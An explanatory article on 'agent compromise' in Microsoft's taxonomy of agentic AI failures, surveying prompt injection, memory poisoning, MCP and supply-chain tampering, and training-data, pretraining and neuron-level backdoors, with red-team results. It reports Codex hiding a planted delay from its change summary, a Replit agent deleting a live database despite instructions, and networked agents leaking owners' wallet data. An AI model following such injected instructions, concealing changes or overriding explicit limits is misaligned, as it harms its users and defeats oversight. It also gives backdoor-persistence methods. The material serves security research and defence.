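# Agent compromise in Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems

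## What Microsoft means by agent compromise

Agent compromise is a security failure in which an attacker takes over an AI agent that already belongs to a system, so that the agent works against its users or owners. The term comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues that Microsoft released in April 2025, lists it first among the security failures it classifies as new to agents.

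An agent here is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, often with tools (such as an email account or a way to run code) and a memory. An agentic AI system consists of one or more agents, their tools, their memory and the links between them. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide or share the work, and often one, the orchestrator, plans it and assigns tasks to the others. One example in the whitepaper is a system that investigates security alerts. Three agents watch the output of different security tools, a shared memory helps them connect alerts, and the system puts incidents in a queue for human analysts. An attacker who controlled one of those agents could keep an alert from reaching the queue.

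Bryan and colleagues interviewed outside practitioners who build agents and agent frameworks. They also consulted Microsoft Research, the company's Security Response Center, its Office of Responsible AI and several groups that build agents. They tested existing systems by trying to make them fail, and reviewed code and threat models (structured accounts of who might attack a system, and how). They call the whole exercise failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a system can fail and working out the consequences of each.

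The first version of the taxonomy is partly a forecast, because it covers designs still in research as well as systems in use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the June 2026 post that introduced version 2, describes the first version as "largely forward-looking". That description fits the agent compromise entry, which uses a hypothetical scenario and includes no incident or test. The whitepaper's only worked experiment is on memory poisoning, a different entry.

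Microsoft's taxonomy classifies 27 failure modes as either security or safety failures, and as either novel or existing. Security failures cause the system to lose confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures harm users or society, as when an agent gives one group worse service than another. Novel failures occur only in agentic systems, while existing failures also occur in other AI systems but become more likely or more damaging once a model can act. Agent compromise is one of six novel security failures.

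### The definition

The entry describes an attacker who compromises an existing agent by giving it new instructions or by controlling the model it runs on. The attack breaks the guardrails already in place (the rules and filters meant to keep a model or agent within permitted behaviour) and introduces a malicious element into the agent or the wider system.

An agent can be compromised through its instructions or through its model. An agent normally works from a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before any user input. An attacker who can add to or override those instructions steers the agent without changing the model. With a hostile model, the bad behaviour comes from the model's training, and the system prompt can be unchanged. The entry gives no example of a hostile model, but *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) has since described how poisoned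 datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

The definition does not include tools or memory, which have their own entries among the taxonomy's existing failures. Tool compromise is tampering with a tool that an agent calls or with what the tool returns, and memory poisoning is planting content in an agent's stored memory to alter its later behaviour. Either can still lead to agent compromise, since a tampered tool can return new instructions and a poisoned memory can store them.

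The definition is unclear in two ways. In the original sentence, the phrase about breaking guardrails directly follows the word "model", so it could apply only to a hostile model or also to hostile instructions. The sample scenario favours the wider reading because it begins with broken guardrails and no change of model. The definition also describes compromise as "the compromise of an existing agent", so it sets no threshold for how much an attacker must change the agent's behaviour. An agent that adds one unwanted line to one email might qualify, as would one that obeys the attacker in everything. The missing threshold became a practical problem when Microsoft revised the taxonomy.

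Bryan and colleagues expect agent compromise mainly in multi-agent systems that give users direct and broad access to the agents, but their definition doesn't require more than one agent. A single assistant with writable instructions would also satisfy it.

### The refusal scenario

In the whitepaper's scenario, an attacker sends a jailbreak, meaning input that makes a model disregard its guardrails, and asks the agent to reject all future requests. The first agent in the system processes this message, which changes its instructions. The attacker steals no data, but the next user to make a legitimate request is refused.

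With an ordinary chatbot, the damage would usually be limited to the attacker's own conversation. Here it reaches a second person, which requires that text from one user can change the agent's lasting instructions and that the agent applies those instructions to everybody. Bryan and colleagues do not explain how the update happens. The agent might rewrite its own prompt, or write to a file or memory that it reads at the start of each session. The attack as they describe it would fail against an agent whose instructions no user can change, or one that starts every session from a clean copy.

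The victim loses availability, which the entry lists as "agent denial of service", one of six possible effects. Users can easily notice a refusal, but an attacker could use the same opening to plant an instruction that copies each later request to an outside address, and the next user would see a normal answer.

### Neighbouring failure modes

The other five novel security failures also put a hostile element inside the system. They differ in where the attacker intervenes.

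| Failure mode | What the attacker does | Example in the whitepaper |
|---|---|---|
| Agent compromise | Takes over an agent already in the system | A jailbreak makes the first agent refuse the next user |
| Agent injection | Adds a new malicious agent | Ten extra agents all vote the same way in a system that decides by consensus |
| Agent impersonation | Adds an agent that the others mistake for an existing one | A second agent with the name "security_agent" receives the work meant for the real one |
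| Agent provisioning poisoning | Tampers with the process that creates agents | An extra step appends text to each new agent's system prompt and so plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present |
| Agent flow manipulation | Ends, redirects or reorders the work as it passes through the system | A crafted prompt makes an agent end its output with STOP, a keyword that halts the run |
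| Multi-agent jailbreaks | Gets the agents to assemble a jailbreak between them | The second-to-last agent emits a complete jailbreak, which the last agent takes in |

Agent compromise and agent injection differ in the access an attacker needs. Injection requires a way to add a new agent to the system, and in one of the whitepaper's examples the attacker does this by gaining access to the code that defines the system. An attacker may be able to compromise an existing agent just by sending it a message. Provisioning poisoning lies between the two, since the owner meant to deploy the agents but they are hostile from their first run.

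Filters often check input from outside the system for known jailbreak patterns. Multi-agent jailbreaks can evade these filters because the complete pattern first appears in a message from one agent to another, which the filters don't check.

Flow manipulation is harder to separate from agent compromise. The agent that writes STOP is an existing agent acting on an attacker's instructions, so it arguably meets the definition of a compromised agent. Compromise can also lead to flow manipulation, since the first impact Bryan and colleagues list for it is manipulation of the agent flow to bypass security controls. A team classifying such an incident could defend either label, or both.

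### Causes and outcomes in one list

Microsoft classifies agent compromise as novel, although the attacks that can cause it are older than agents. They include jailbreaks, model poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in outside content that a model reads and then follows. Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection XPIA and lists it as an existing failure. The case for calling agent compromise novel therefore has to rest on the result. Nobody could take over an agent before agents existed, and a chatbot that gives one user a bad answer does not pass it on to other agents or change what they do next. That case is reasonable, but Microsoft does not judge memory poisoning by its result in the same way. It classifies memory poisoning by the method of attack, as an existing failure, because a few earlier AI systems had memory, even though it expects memory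 poisoning to be both more likely and more damaging in agents.

The taxonomy also lists multi-agent jailbreaks as a failure mode and gives agent compromise as their primary impact, so one item in the list is a cause of another. Suppose an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent stores them in memory and follows them from then on. Anyone counting incidents by failure mode would count this one three times, as indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and agent compromise.

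Other researchers have tried to keep the two apart. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources and identified 284 distinct attacks on agentic systems. They assigned each attack to exactly one class, based on the mechanism that decides whether it works, and recorded the attacker's objective, the impact and the persistence in separate fields. None of their eight classes is agent compromise. They would classify the refusal scenario by its mechanism and record the loss of service and the lasting change to the agent in other fields. *AgentDoG* (2026) similarly separates the source of a risk, the failure mode and the real-world harm. It uses "failure mode" to mean how the agent misbehaves once the risk is present, which is narrower than Microsoft's use.

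Sorting attacks by mechanism can be difficult. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* reports that the company merged prompt injection and jailbreak in the second version of its taxonomy because staff found the distinction hard to apply. Cisco expects that five researchers would not all label the hardest cases the same way. A broad category such as agent compromise at least lets an engineer classify the attack without choosing between the two labels, since the agent is under hostile control either way.

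### What version 2 changed

By June 2026 Microsoft had made part of this criticism itself. In its post on version 2, it acknowledged that the original taxonomy covered agent compromise but did not sufficiently distinguish the mechanism of the compromise from the aim of redirecting the agent's goal. Microsoft therefore added a category called goal hijacking, in which the attacker's instructions look like part of the legitimate task and silently change the goal the agent ultimately serves, without fully compromising the agent.

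For example, an agent might be asked to recommend a supplier, and one of the bids might include a sentence saying that company policy favours holders of a certificate that only that bidder has. The agent reads every bid, stays within its permissions and delivers its recommendation in the usual form, but it is now acting in that bidder's interest.

A hijacked agent meets most of the 2025 definition of agent compromise, because it is an existing agent with new, attacker-controlled instructions. Whether it meets the rest is unclear, because the definition doesn't specify whether the instructions must also break a guardrail or how much control counts as compromise. Microsoft's post uses the word "fully" in its account of goal hijacking, which implies a threshold, but does not say where that threshold lies. The most workable interpretation is that a hijacked agent still operates within its rules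 and a compromised one does not, though Microsoft has not stated this. The post announces seven new categories but gives no new definition of agent compromise.

The revision also keeps the original structure. Microsoft added the attacker's aim to the list as another item, whereas Truong-Le and colleagues would have made it a separate field. Agent compromise is the outcome of one entry, but it is also the starting point of another new category, inter-agent trust escalation, in which an already compromised agent claims false permissions from an orchestrator.

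How much the overlap between categories matters depends on how the taxonomy is used. Microsoft calls the revised version "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", and tells builders to consider whether each category of failure can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. Overlap does little harm there, because a team that considers the same attack under two headings loses some time but may catch something on the second pass. When Microsoft launched the first version, it likewise recommended using the taxonomy at the design stage and to plan tests before release, and called it a first iteration.

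Microsoft also wanted a shared vocabulary, and the overlap is a bigger problem for that goal because a shared term is of little use if two teams define its boundary differently. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) repeats the term, but in a summary of Microsoft's own list, which is weak evidence that the field has adopted it. Truong-Le and colleagues found that sources often use different terms for similar mechanisms.

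### The nearest OWASP categories

The main alternative vocabulary comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025), a nonprofit-led community whose lists of software risks many security teams use as a baseline. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025 with more than 100 contributors, has no category called agent compromise, but two of its categories together cover most of what Microsoft means by the term.

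The first item on the list, agent goal hijack (ASI01), covers attackers who redirect an agent's goals or plans through injected instructions or poisoned content. The last, rogue agents (ASI10), covers agents that drift or are compromised and then behave harmfully beyond their intended scope. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* places prompt injection under goal hijack and compromised agents under rogue agents. Under that mapping, the refusal scenario could carry both codes, ASI01 for how the attacker gets in and ASI10 for the agent's state afterwards. A hostile model fits less easily, and its closest match may be ASI04, which covers tampered components in the supply chain.

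OWASP's category "rogue agents" is also broader than Microsoft's term, because it doesn't require an attacker. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the category as misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and gives the example of a coding agent on the platform Replit. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), that agent reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on code changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Nobody had taken over the agent, so the case counts as a rogue agent under OWASP's definition but not as agent compromise under Microsoft's. Of the 487 publicly disclosed events in the registry, 92 were likewise safety failures that no adversary triggered.

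OWASP's categories also overlap. Kumar and colleagues allow one record to have several of the codes, so they do not use the codes to measure how common each risk is. The Microsoft and OWASP vocabularies are also not independent, so agreement between them should not count as two separate findings. Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, and his colleague Daniel Jones served on the expert board that reviewed the OWASP list, and Microsoft's whitepaper cites an earlier OWASP document on agent threats.

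### How pressing Microsoft considers it

Shortly after the whitepaper appeared, Bryan described four of its entries as "more immediate challenges", namely agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, human-in-the-loop bypass (getting past the point where a person must approve an action) and memory poisoning. Lemos (2025) reported the remark in *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk*, an article in the security publication Dark Reading on 7 May. Bryan based it on the team's research and its experience with systems then in development, and gave no figures.

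Agent compromise is the only one of the four that the taxonomy classes as novel. A year later, Microsoft's red team reported that it had exploited human-in-the-loop bypass more consistently than any other failure, and had frequently seen indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning, often in combination. Its summary of those engagements gives no separate frequency for agent compromise. The omission makes sense if agent compromise is mostly a result of the other attacks, but it means that Bryan's ranking of agent compromise has not been directly tested.

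## How an attacker takes over an existing agent

An attacker can reach an agent through the text it reads, its memory, its tools or the model it runs on. Memory and tools count as routes to agent compromise only when they carry new instructions into the agent.

### Instructions

The simplest attack is to send the agent a message, as in the refusal scenario. The attacker needs an account or some other way to talk to the agent, and the message has to get past any filters on user input. Indirect prompt injection requires less access, because the attacker only has to put instructions in a web page, document or email that the agent will read. Bryan and colleagues say this works because the agent can't distinguish instructions from data. They call indirect prompt injection potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, because many agents read outside content and because it leads to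 other failures. Microsoft's red team later found it the most reliable way in.

The instructions can also be invisible to people. Version 2 of the taxonomy has a category for agents that operate a graphical interface. An attacker can steer these agents with text too small for a person to read, elements outside the visible part of the screen, or instructions inside an image.

By either path, the instructions first enter the agent's context, which is the text the model uses to choose its next action. A new session normally starts without them, but an attack can succeed within a single session. Version 2 includes "session context contamination", in which an attacker plants material early in a long session to bias later steps without any single step triggering a safety control. An attack can also recur without any lasting change to the agent. In one example from the whitepaper, an attacker adds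 a document with hidden instructions to a store that the agent searches, and the agent follows them every time it retrieves the document. Restarting the agent would not help, because the instructions are in the store.

An attacker can also plant standing instructions, which last longer. Many coding agents read and trust a project file called AGENTS.md, which holds conventions and directions for the project. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The company's red team wrote a malicious software library and made a small program depend on it. A developer then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. When the library ran during the build, it checked for an environment variable specific to Codex and wrote its own AGENTS.md. The new file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program,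 ignore the user's request and keep the delay out of all summaries.

Codex followed the instructions, and the resulting program had the delay and the old greeting. Codex also inserted a code comment with an instruction for AI summarisers not to mention the delay, and the summary of the proposed change left the delay out.

The attacker in this test could already run code in the build environment, which is a considerable advantage. NVIDIA reported the finding in July 2025. In August OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment. However, the attack does add to the risk by putting the delay in the project's own code, where it would remain after somebody removed the library. A reviewer who read the changed lines could have caught it, since it was in plain view. Codex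 worked in a new isolated environment, so the planted file might not have outlasted the task, but the library could write it again at the next build.

### Memory

An agent with memory can store a single message as a lasting instruction. Bryan and colleagues tested this in 2025 on an email assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. The assistant had three kinds of memory: procedural (how to do things), episodic (past events) and semantic (facts). It had tools to read and write all three, and it decided what to store. It could respond to an email, ignore it or notify the user.

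The attacker only needed to get an email into the inbox. The poisoned email looked like a routine question about technical documentation, but it also asked the assistant to forward future correspondence about the company's code and APIs (the interfaces programs use to communicate) to an outside address. The assistant saved this request in its semantic memory. The test then used 30 ordinary emails, ten for each of the three actions. Only the ten that called for a response were relevant to the attack, because they all concerned code and APIs.

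The assistant forwarded the correspondence in four of the ten cases. In the other six, it responded without checking its memory. Bryan and colleagues then changed the system prompt, telling the assistant to search its memory before responding to any email and to save new information relevant to the user's work. After this change, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Better use of memory strengthened the attack because the assistant did not check whether a stored memory was genuine. The six failures came from an unreliable lookup. Any owner would want to fix that fault, but fixing it removed the only obstacle to the attack. A later Microsoft post on memory poisoning describes the same problem in AI assistants generally. Once an injected instruction is in memory, the assistant treats it as a legitimate preference of the user.

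Ten cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With four successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 17% to 69%. The whitepaper gives no exact count for the second result. If that test also used ten relevant emails, "over 80%" means at least nine successes, and the interval for nine is about 60% to 98%, which overlaps the first. The explanation is better supported than the percentages, because Bryan and colleagues attributed the failures to a specific missing step and the success rate rose when they added it.

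The attack was also hard to notice. When given a simple request to forward emails, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its response, which revealed the attack. When the request was reworded, the assistant answered the sender normally and then forwarded the thread. It continued to process unrelated emails correctly.

A poisoned memory lasts until someone deletes or corrects it, and clearing the current conversation does not remove it. Microsoft notes in its 2026 revision that a single successful injection is enough, because the agent carries the instruction into later sessions. The attempt fails if the agent never stores the message, never retrieves it, or cannot carry out the instruction, for instance because it has no permission to send mail outside the company.

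### Tools

In the whitepaper's example of tool compromise, an attacker gains access to the code of a plugin that sends documents to an outside service, then replaces the service's address with their own. The agent calls the plugin as usual, and the documents go to the attacker. This is tool compromise without agent compromise, because the agent's instructions and model are unchanged and it chose the correct action.

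The agent itself becomes compromised when the tool gives it new instructions. A tampered search tool, for example, could add a line to its results telling the agent to send the next file it opens to an outside address. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, and like other forms it fails when the agent treats the line as data. That defence doesn't stop the redirected plugin, which works without the model following any new instructions. The owner would have to restrict the addresses the plugin can contact, or notice that its code has changed.

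Tools have become a more direct source of instructions since 2025 because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Microsoft calls the de facto standard for connecting models to external tools. A program called an MCP server offers tools to an agent and describes each one in ordinary language. The model uses those descriptions to decide which tool to call and how, so an attacker who controls a description can give the model instructions before the agent has called any tool. Version 2 covers this under "MCP / plugin abuse", which also includes servers that inject instructions while running and malicious servers that override the behaviour of trusted ones connected to the same agent. According to Microsoft, 99 entries for MCP-related software were published in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities in 2025.

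A related new category, agentic supply chain compromise, covers components that builders obtain from others, including plugins, MCP servers and prompt templates. While a conventional supply chain attack delivers malicious code, these components can deliver natural-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour, so the attacker doesn't have to alter any compiled program. The change lasts as long as the component stays installed, and it can affect every agent that uses it. A poisoned tool description from a public registry belongs to both this category and agent compromise.

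Microsoft's main evidence that this problem is growing comes from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026. It collected more than 336,000 stars on GitHub, and users created over 2,100 agents within 48 hours of its release. A security audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities, one of which let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. In the first week, more than 1,800 exposed installations leaked access keys and other credentials. Its marketplace for add-ons, called skills, contained 336 malicious ones, some of them credential stealers posing as trading bots.

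These figures show how quickly an insecure agent framework can spread, but they are not counts of compromised agents. A leaked key or a credential stealer is a conventional security failure, whether or not a language model is involved. The same applies to an attack on Microsoft's own agent framework in November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two malicious releases on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, stole cloud and developer credentials as soon as Python started. The malicious code worked without an agent following any instructions. An attacker could later use stolen credentials to rewrite an agent's instructions, and that step would be agent compromise.

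Coding agents can also install the hostile tool themselves. SecurityWeek's *‘SymJack’ Attack Turns AI Coding Agents Into Supply Chain Attack Delivery Systems* describes malicious code repositories that trick agents into silently installing an attacker's MCP server. The attacker needs only to get a developer's agent to work on the repository. One expected safeguard is to lock a plugin to a reviewed version. However, Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, reports that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the reviewed version but never verified that the code they received matched it. The security firm AIR Security disclosed this flaw in September 2026 under the name Plugin4Shell.

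### The model

An attacker can take over an agent through its model, even if the agent's instructions, memory and tools are all clean. Developers usually download a model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the work they want done. An attacker can tamper with those examples or with the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour. Minnich and colleagues describe attacks on coding agents that use both methods.

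Attackers usually aim to plant a backdoor, which makes the agent perform their chosen action when it reads a trigger. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to plant one in open models from the Qwen and Llama families. They used two standard sets of tasks: τ-Bench, in which an agent serves customers by calling tools, and WebArena, in which it navigates websites. In each case the malicious action was to send private information to an attacker's server.

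The most direct attack added poisoned examples to the training data. On τ-Bench, 100 poisoned examples alongside some 4,000 clean ones produced an agent that leaked data in 97% of the tasks containing the trigger. With 80 poisoned examples the success rate was about 1%, and 40 had no effect. On WebArena, 454 poisoned examples (1% of the data) produced a 99% success rate. The poisoned agents completed their ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data, so performance tests did not reveal the poisoning.

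Another of their attacks required no access to the training data. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent do tasks, then train a smaller model on the records. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in the web pages and tool outputs that the teacher would encounter. The teacher followed them, and the smaller model learned to do the same from the records. Before training, the smaller model obeyed the hidden instructions in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. After training, it obeyed them in 100% and about 92%, respectively.

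They then tried several defences. The table gives the share of poisoned cases each one caught and the share of clean cases it wrongly flagged. The guardrail models' figures are from the direct attack on the training data.

| Defence | Caught, WebArena | False alarms, WebArena | Caught, τ-Bench | False alarms, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four guardrail models screening the training data | 0.1–7.5% | 0.1–9.3% | 0–7.8% | 0.2–51.8% |
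| Watch the Weights, which looks for unusual activity inside the running model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 nano judging the agent's actions | 89% | 0% | 88% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini judging the agent's actions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 judging the agent's actions | 29% | 0% | 23% | 34% |

Watch the Weights caught everything because it flagged nearly everything, including normal behaviour. Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the data used to define normal behaviour, which differed from the agent's real tasks, so a better match might improve it. The judges did much better on WebArena than on τ-Bench. Sending data to a server is often legitimate, and a judge needs the user's goal and the earlier steps to recognise when it isn't. One screening model, AprielGuard, caught 69% of the teacher-produced poisoned WebArena records, with no false alarms. It still missed more than 370,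 and 225 poisoned examples had been enough in the direct attack to give the backdoor some effect.

### Whether a backdoor survives further training

An attacker who publishes a backdoored model cannot control how its new owner trains it further. Boisvert and colleagues found that further training on clean data did little to remove the backdoor, which still worked in over 90% of τ-Bench tasks and in all WebArena tasks.

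Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, got a very different result with coding agents. Their trigger was a comment in a code file, and the malicious action was to upload a file of credentials. The backdoor worked every time at first, but after clean fine-tuning it worked in 8%, 20% and 7% of attempts on models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The developer's next stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and after it the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 attempts, so a one-point change is a single attempt, too small a difference to show an effect by itself.

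Zhan and colleagues relate survival to the strength of the original backdoor and to how far clean training pulls against it. They approximate the effect of one step of clean training as

$$L_b(\theta') \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, G_b \cdot G_c$$

Here $L_b$ is the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is very likely to issue the malicious command when the trigger is present. The weights are $\theta$ before the step and $\theta'$ after it, and $\eta$ is the step size. $G_b$ and $G_c$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean-training loss, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. Clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor if the product of the two gradients is negative, but reinforces the backdoor if the product is positive.

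An attacker might also use the formula to make a backdoor last. Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored models a little further before release, to strengthen the backdoor and make the product positive. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor then worked in 74% of cases after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The 30-billion-parameter model ended at 36%. The attacker needed to know the agent's kind of work and the software around the model, but not the developer's data.

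The two studies may have reached different results for ordinary backdoors because the backdoors differed in strength at the start. Boisvert and colleagues began with models trained on data that was 25% or 50% poisoned, but the tasks and training also differed, so neither study settles the question. Planting the backdoor also made Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model worse at programming. It solved 101 of 300 standard problems before they inserted the backdoor and 20 afterwards, and a developer who compared it with the original would very likely notice the drop.

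An attacker can plant the poison even earlier, in the web text from which a model first learns language. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. When a file path contained a particular company's name, their largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so for 10.5% of prompts. This measure fits an attacker who gets many chances, but it is a poor guide to how often a single try would succeed. The poisoned share amounts to 100 million tokens, which is a lot of text to plant, although some effect remained with far less poisoned text.

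All these experiments build a new agent on a poisoned model, whereas Microsoft's definition concerns an existing agent. An attacker would come closest to that definition by replacing the model of an agent already in service, for instance through a routine update. No later training would then weaken the backdoor, and it would last until the owner replaced the model again. Restarting the agent or clearing its memory would not remove it.

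Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker can plant a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units in a model, though advanced agents can spot the edits. Melfi (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, describes the method as reprogramming dormant neurons. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, explains that it requires no retraining and makes the agent execute an attacker's command when the trigger appears. According to Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Microsoft had not yet seen anyone use it in a real attack.

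## What a compromised agent does to the system around it

A compromised agent keeps its permissions, and the other agents continue to accept its messages. Bryan and colleagues describe the possible impacts as broad and highly dependent on the system's architecture, and they name four.

### Four impacts in one system

The whitepaper's security-monitoring system can illustrate all four, although Bryan and colleagues do not trace an attack through it. Its three agents handle threat intelligence, analysis of hosts (individual computers) and malware. The system ranks the incidents in the analysts' queue and uses the analysts' feedback to improve.

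Suppose an attacker hides instructions in the text of a malicious file. The malware agent reads the file and follows the instructions from then on.

| Impact | What the malware agent might do | What the rest of the system receives |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing security controls | Skip the tool that runs suspicious files in isolation, and record the file as harmless | A clean verdict with no test behind it |
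| Intercepting data passed between agents | Copy the host-analysis agent's notes on infected computers to the attacker, or edit them | The correct notes if the agent only copies them, false ones if it edits them |
| Altering communication between agents | Withhold the finding that connects two alerts | Two minor alerts instead of one serious incident |
| Making the agent do a different job | Stop analysing files and invent incidents | A queue full of false incidents, with the real ones far down |

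The clean verdict in the first row affects every later step. The threat-intelligence agent has no reason to compare the file with known attacks. The host-analysis agent may still detect that the infected computer is behaving oddly, but Bryan and colleagues do not specify whether one agent alone can put an incident in the queue. The analysts get a weak alert if it can, and no alert if the system requires two agents to agree.

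Analysts' feedback could make this worse. An analyst who sees a weak alert beside a clean verdict may well close the alert as a false alarm, and the system could then learn to rank similar alerts lower.

Each impact also depends on the agent's access. If the malware agent can write only to the shared memory and the queue, it can falsify data, but it needs an outside connection to send the notes to the attacker.

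The first and third impacts overlap, since an agent that withholds a message may both evade a control and change the outcome. Bryan and colleagues include other agents among the controls an attacker might bypass. For example, if a fourth agent reviewed every suspicious file, the malware agent could avoid the review by not submitting the file.

### Six effects

The entry lists six effects on the system and its users. Two, agent misalignment and agent action abuse, are easy to confuse. Misalignment means an agent or system pursues a purpose its user or creator does not want, whether because of an attack or an accidental fault in its data or model. In action abuse, an attacker uses the agent's ability to act to carry out a malicious task. The agent keeps its original intent but also serves the attacker's.

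The email assistant in Microsoft's memory-poisoning experiment is an example of action abuse, because it kept answering emails while forwarding some of them to the attacker. The malware agent would be another example if it analysed every file correctly but also sent the attacker a copy of each report. If it declared every file harmless, it would be misaligned. If it cleared only the attacker's files, either label would be defensible, since it would still do its original job for the others.

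An owner might detect misalignment from the agent's bad work, but action abuse can leave the normal work intact, so the owner has to look for the extra action.

The other four effects are:

- Incorrect decision-making, when flawed information or a flawed process leads the system or its user to a wrong decision.
- Agent denial of service, when the system can no longer perform its intended function, or performs it so badly that it is unusable.
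- User harm, which includes physical and psychosocial harm from the agent's actions or output.
- User trust erosion, when users lose trust in a system, process or organisation and this affects their later dealings with it.

One effect can lead to another. An analyst who relies on the clean verdict makes an incorrect decision, and the attack that follows may harm users. Trust falls only when somebody discovers the compromise, so a well-hidden one may not affect trust for a long time.

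The taxonomy lists the same six effects for all six novel security failures, so the effects alone don't show which failure occurred. If investigators find that the analysts closed a real alert, for example, the attacker might have taken over the malware agent, added a fake one, or tampered with the process that created the real one. Bryan and colleagues expect agent impersonation to have a lower impact than agent compromise, but they list the same effects for both.

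The list also omits impact outside the agent's intended environment, one of the eight effects the whitepaper defines. Agent compromise could easily cause it. For example, sending company emails to an outsider seems to fit the description, yet no entry in the taxonomy lists this effect.

### Gaining another agent's permissions

A compromised agent can also try to get permissions that its owner never gave it. Version 2 of the taxonomy calls this inter-agent trust escalation. The agent claims a false identity, or more permissions than it has, and the orchestrator accepts the claim without independently checking it.

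Microsoft compares this to the "confused deputy" problem in ordinary software, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing authority that the attacker lacks. In a multi-agent system, the deception is in natural language.

The monitoring system has no orchestrator, but suppose its owner adds one and gives only the host-analysis agent permission to disconnect computers from the network. The compromised malware agent could send the orchestrator a disconnection request, falsely claiming to have taken over host analysis during an outage. If the orchestrator accepts the claim, the attacker can disconnect any computer the system covers. An orchestrator that verified the agent's identity and permissions would reject the request.

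Microsoft says tests of the model alone will miss this failure, so finding it requires testing the whole system. Its June 2026 post gives no results for this failure.

### Spread through a network of agents

An attacker may not need extra permissions if one agent can persuade the next. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human owner. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several GPT-5-class models, which newer models have since surpassed. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so the agents could act without waiting for a person. They could post in a forum, send direct messages, schedule meetings, make payments and trade goods.

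The platform had some protections. Agents voted on one another's posts, and a low score restricted an agent's access to certain tools. The platform also limited each agent's tool use and made it wait 30 minutes between posts. By the time of the tests, the agents had weeks of conversation history.

In one attack, the researchers sent a single agent a message that looked like a relay game. The instructions were to retrieve the owner's private wallet data, send it back, and forward the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It used over 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for.

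Besides passing on a harmful message, each of these six agents followed an attacker's instructions against its own owner, which meets the broad reading of Microsoft's definition of agent compromise. The compromise may have been temporary, since Microsoft Research reports no lasting change to the agents' instructions.

In the original account, the message reached six agents on a platform that had more than 100. A later post, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), makes the result sound larger by saying that single malicious messages spread through more than 100 agents.

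The clearest compromise came from another attack using three fake accounts with official-sounding names. Each account contacted agents about an invented audit and named the other two as co-auditors who could confirm it, so an agent that tried to verify the story ended up asking the attacker. Many agents complied, though Microsoft Research gives no count. One agent named five others it had exchanged direct messages with and summarised each conversation.

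Another agent ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt. This is agent compromise even under a narrow definition, because an outsider's message changed the agent's standing instructions. It also shows one way the update in Microsoft's refusal scenario could happen. Microsoft Research does not report what the added text was or whether it changed the agent's later behaviour.

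### Harm without a takeover

In a third attack, the researchers got one agent to post a false warning about another, then prompted a few others to upvote it and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some agents invented supporting evidence. One agent called the thread a "vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

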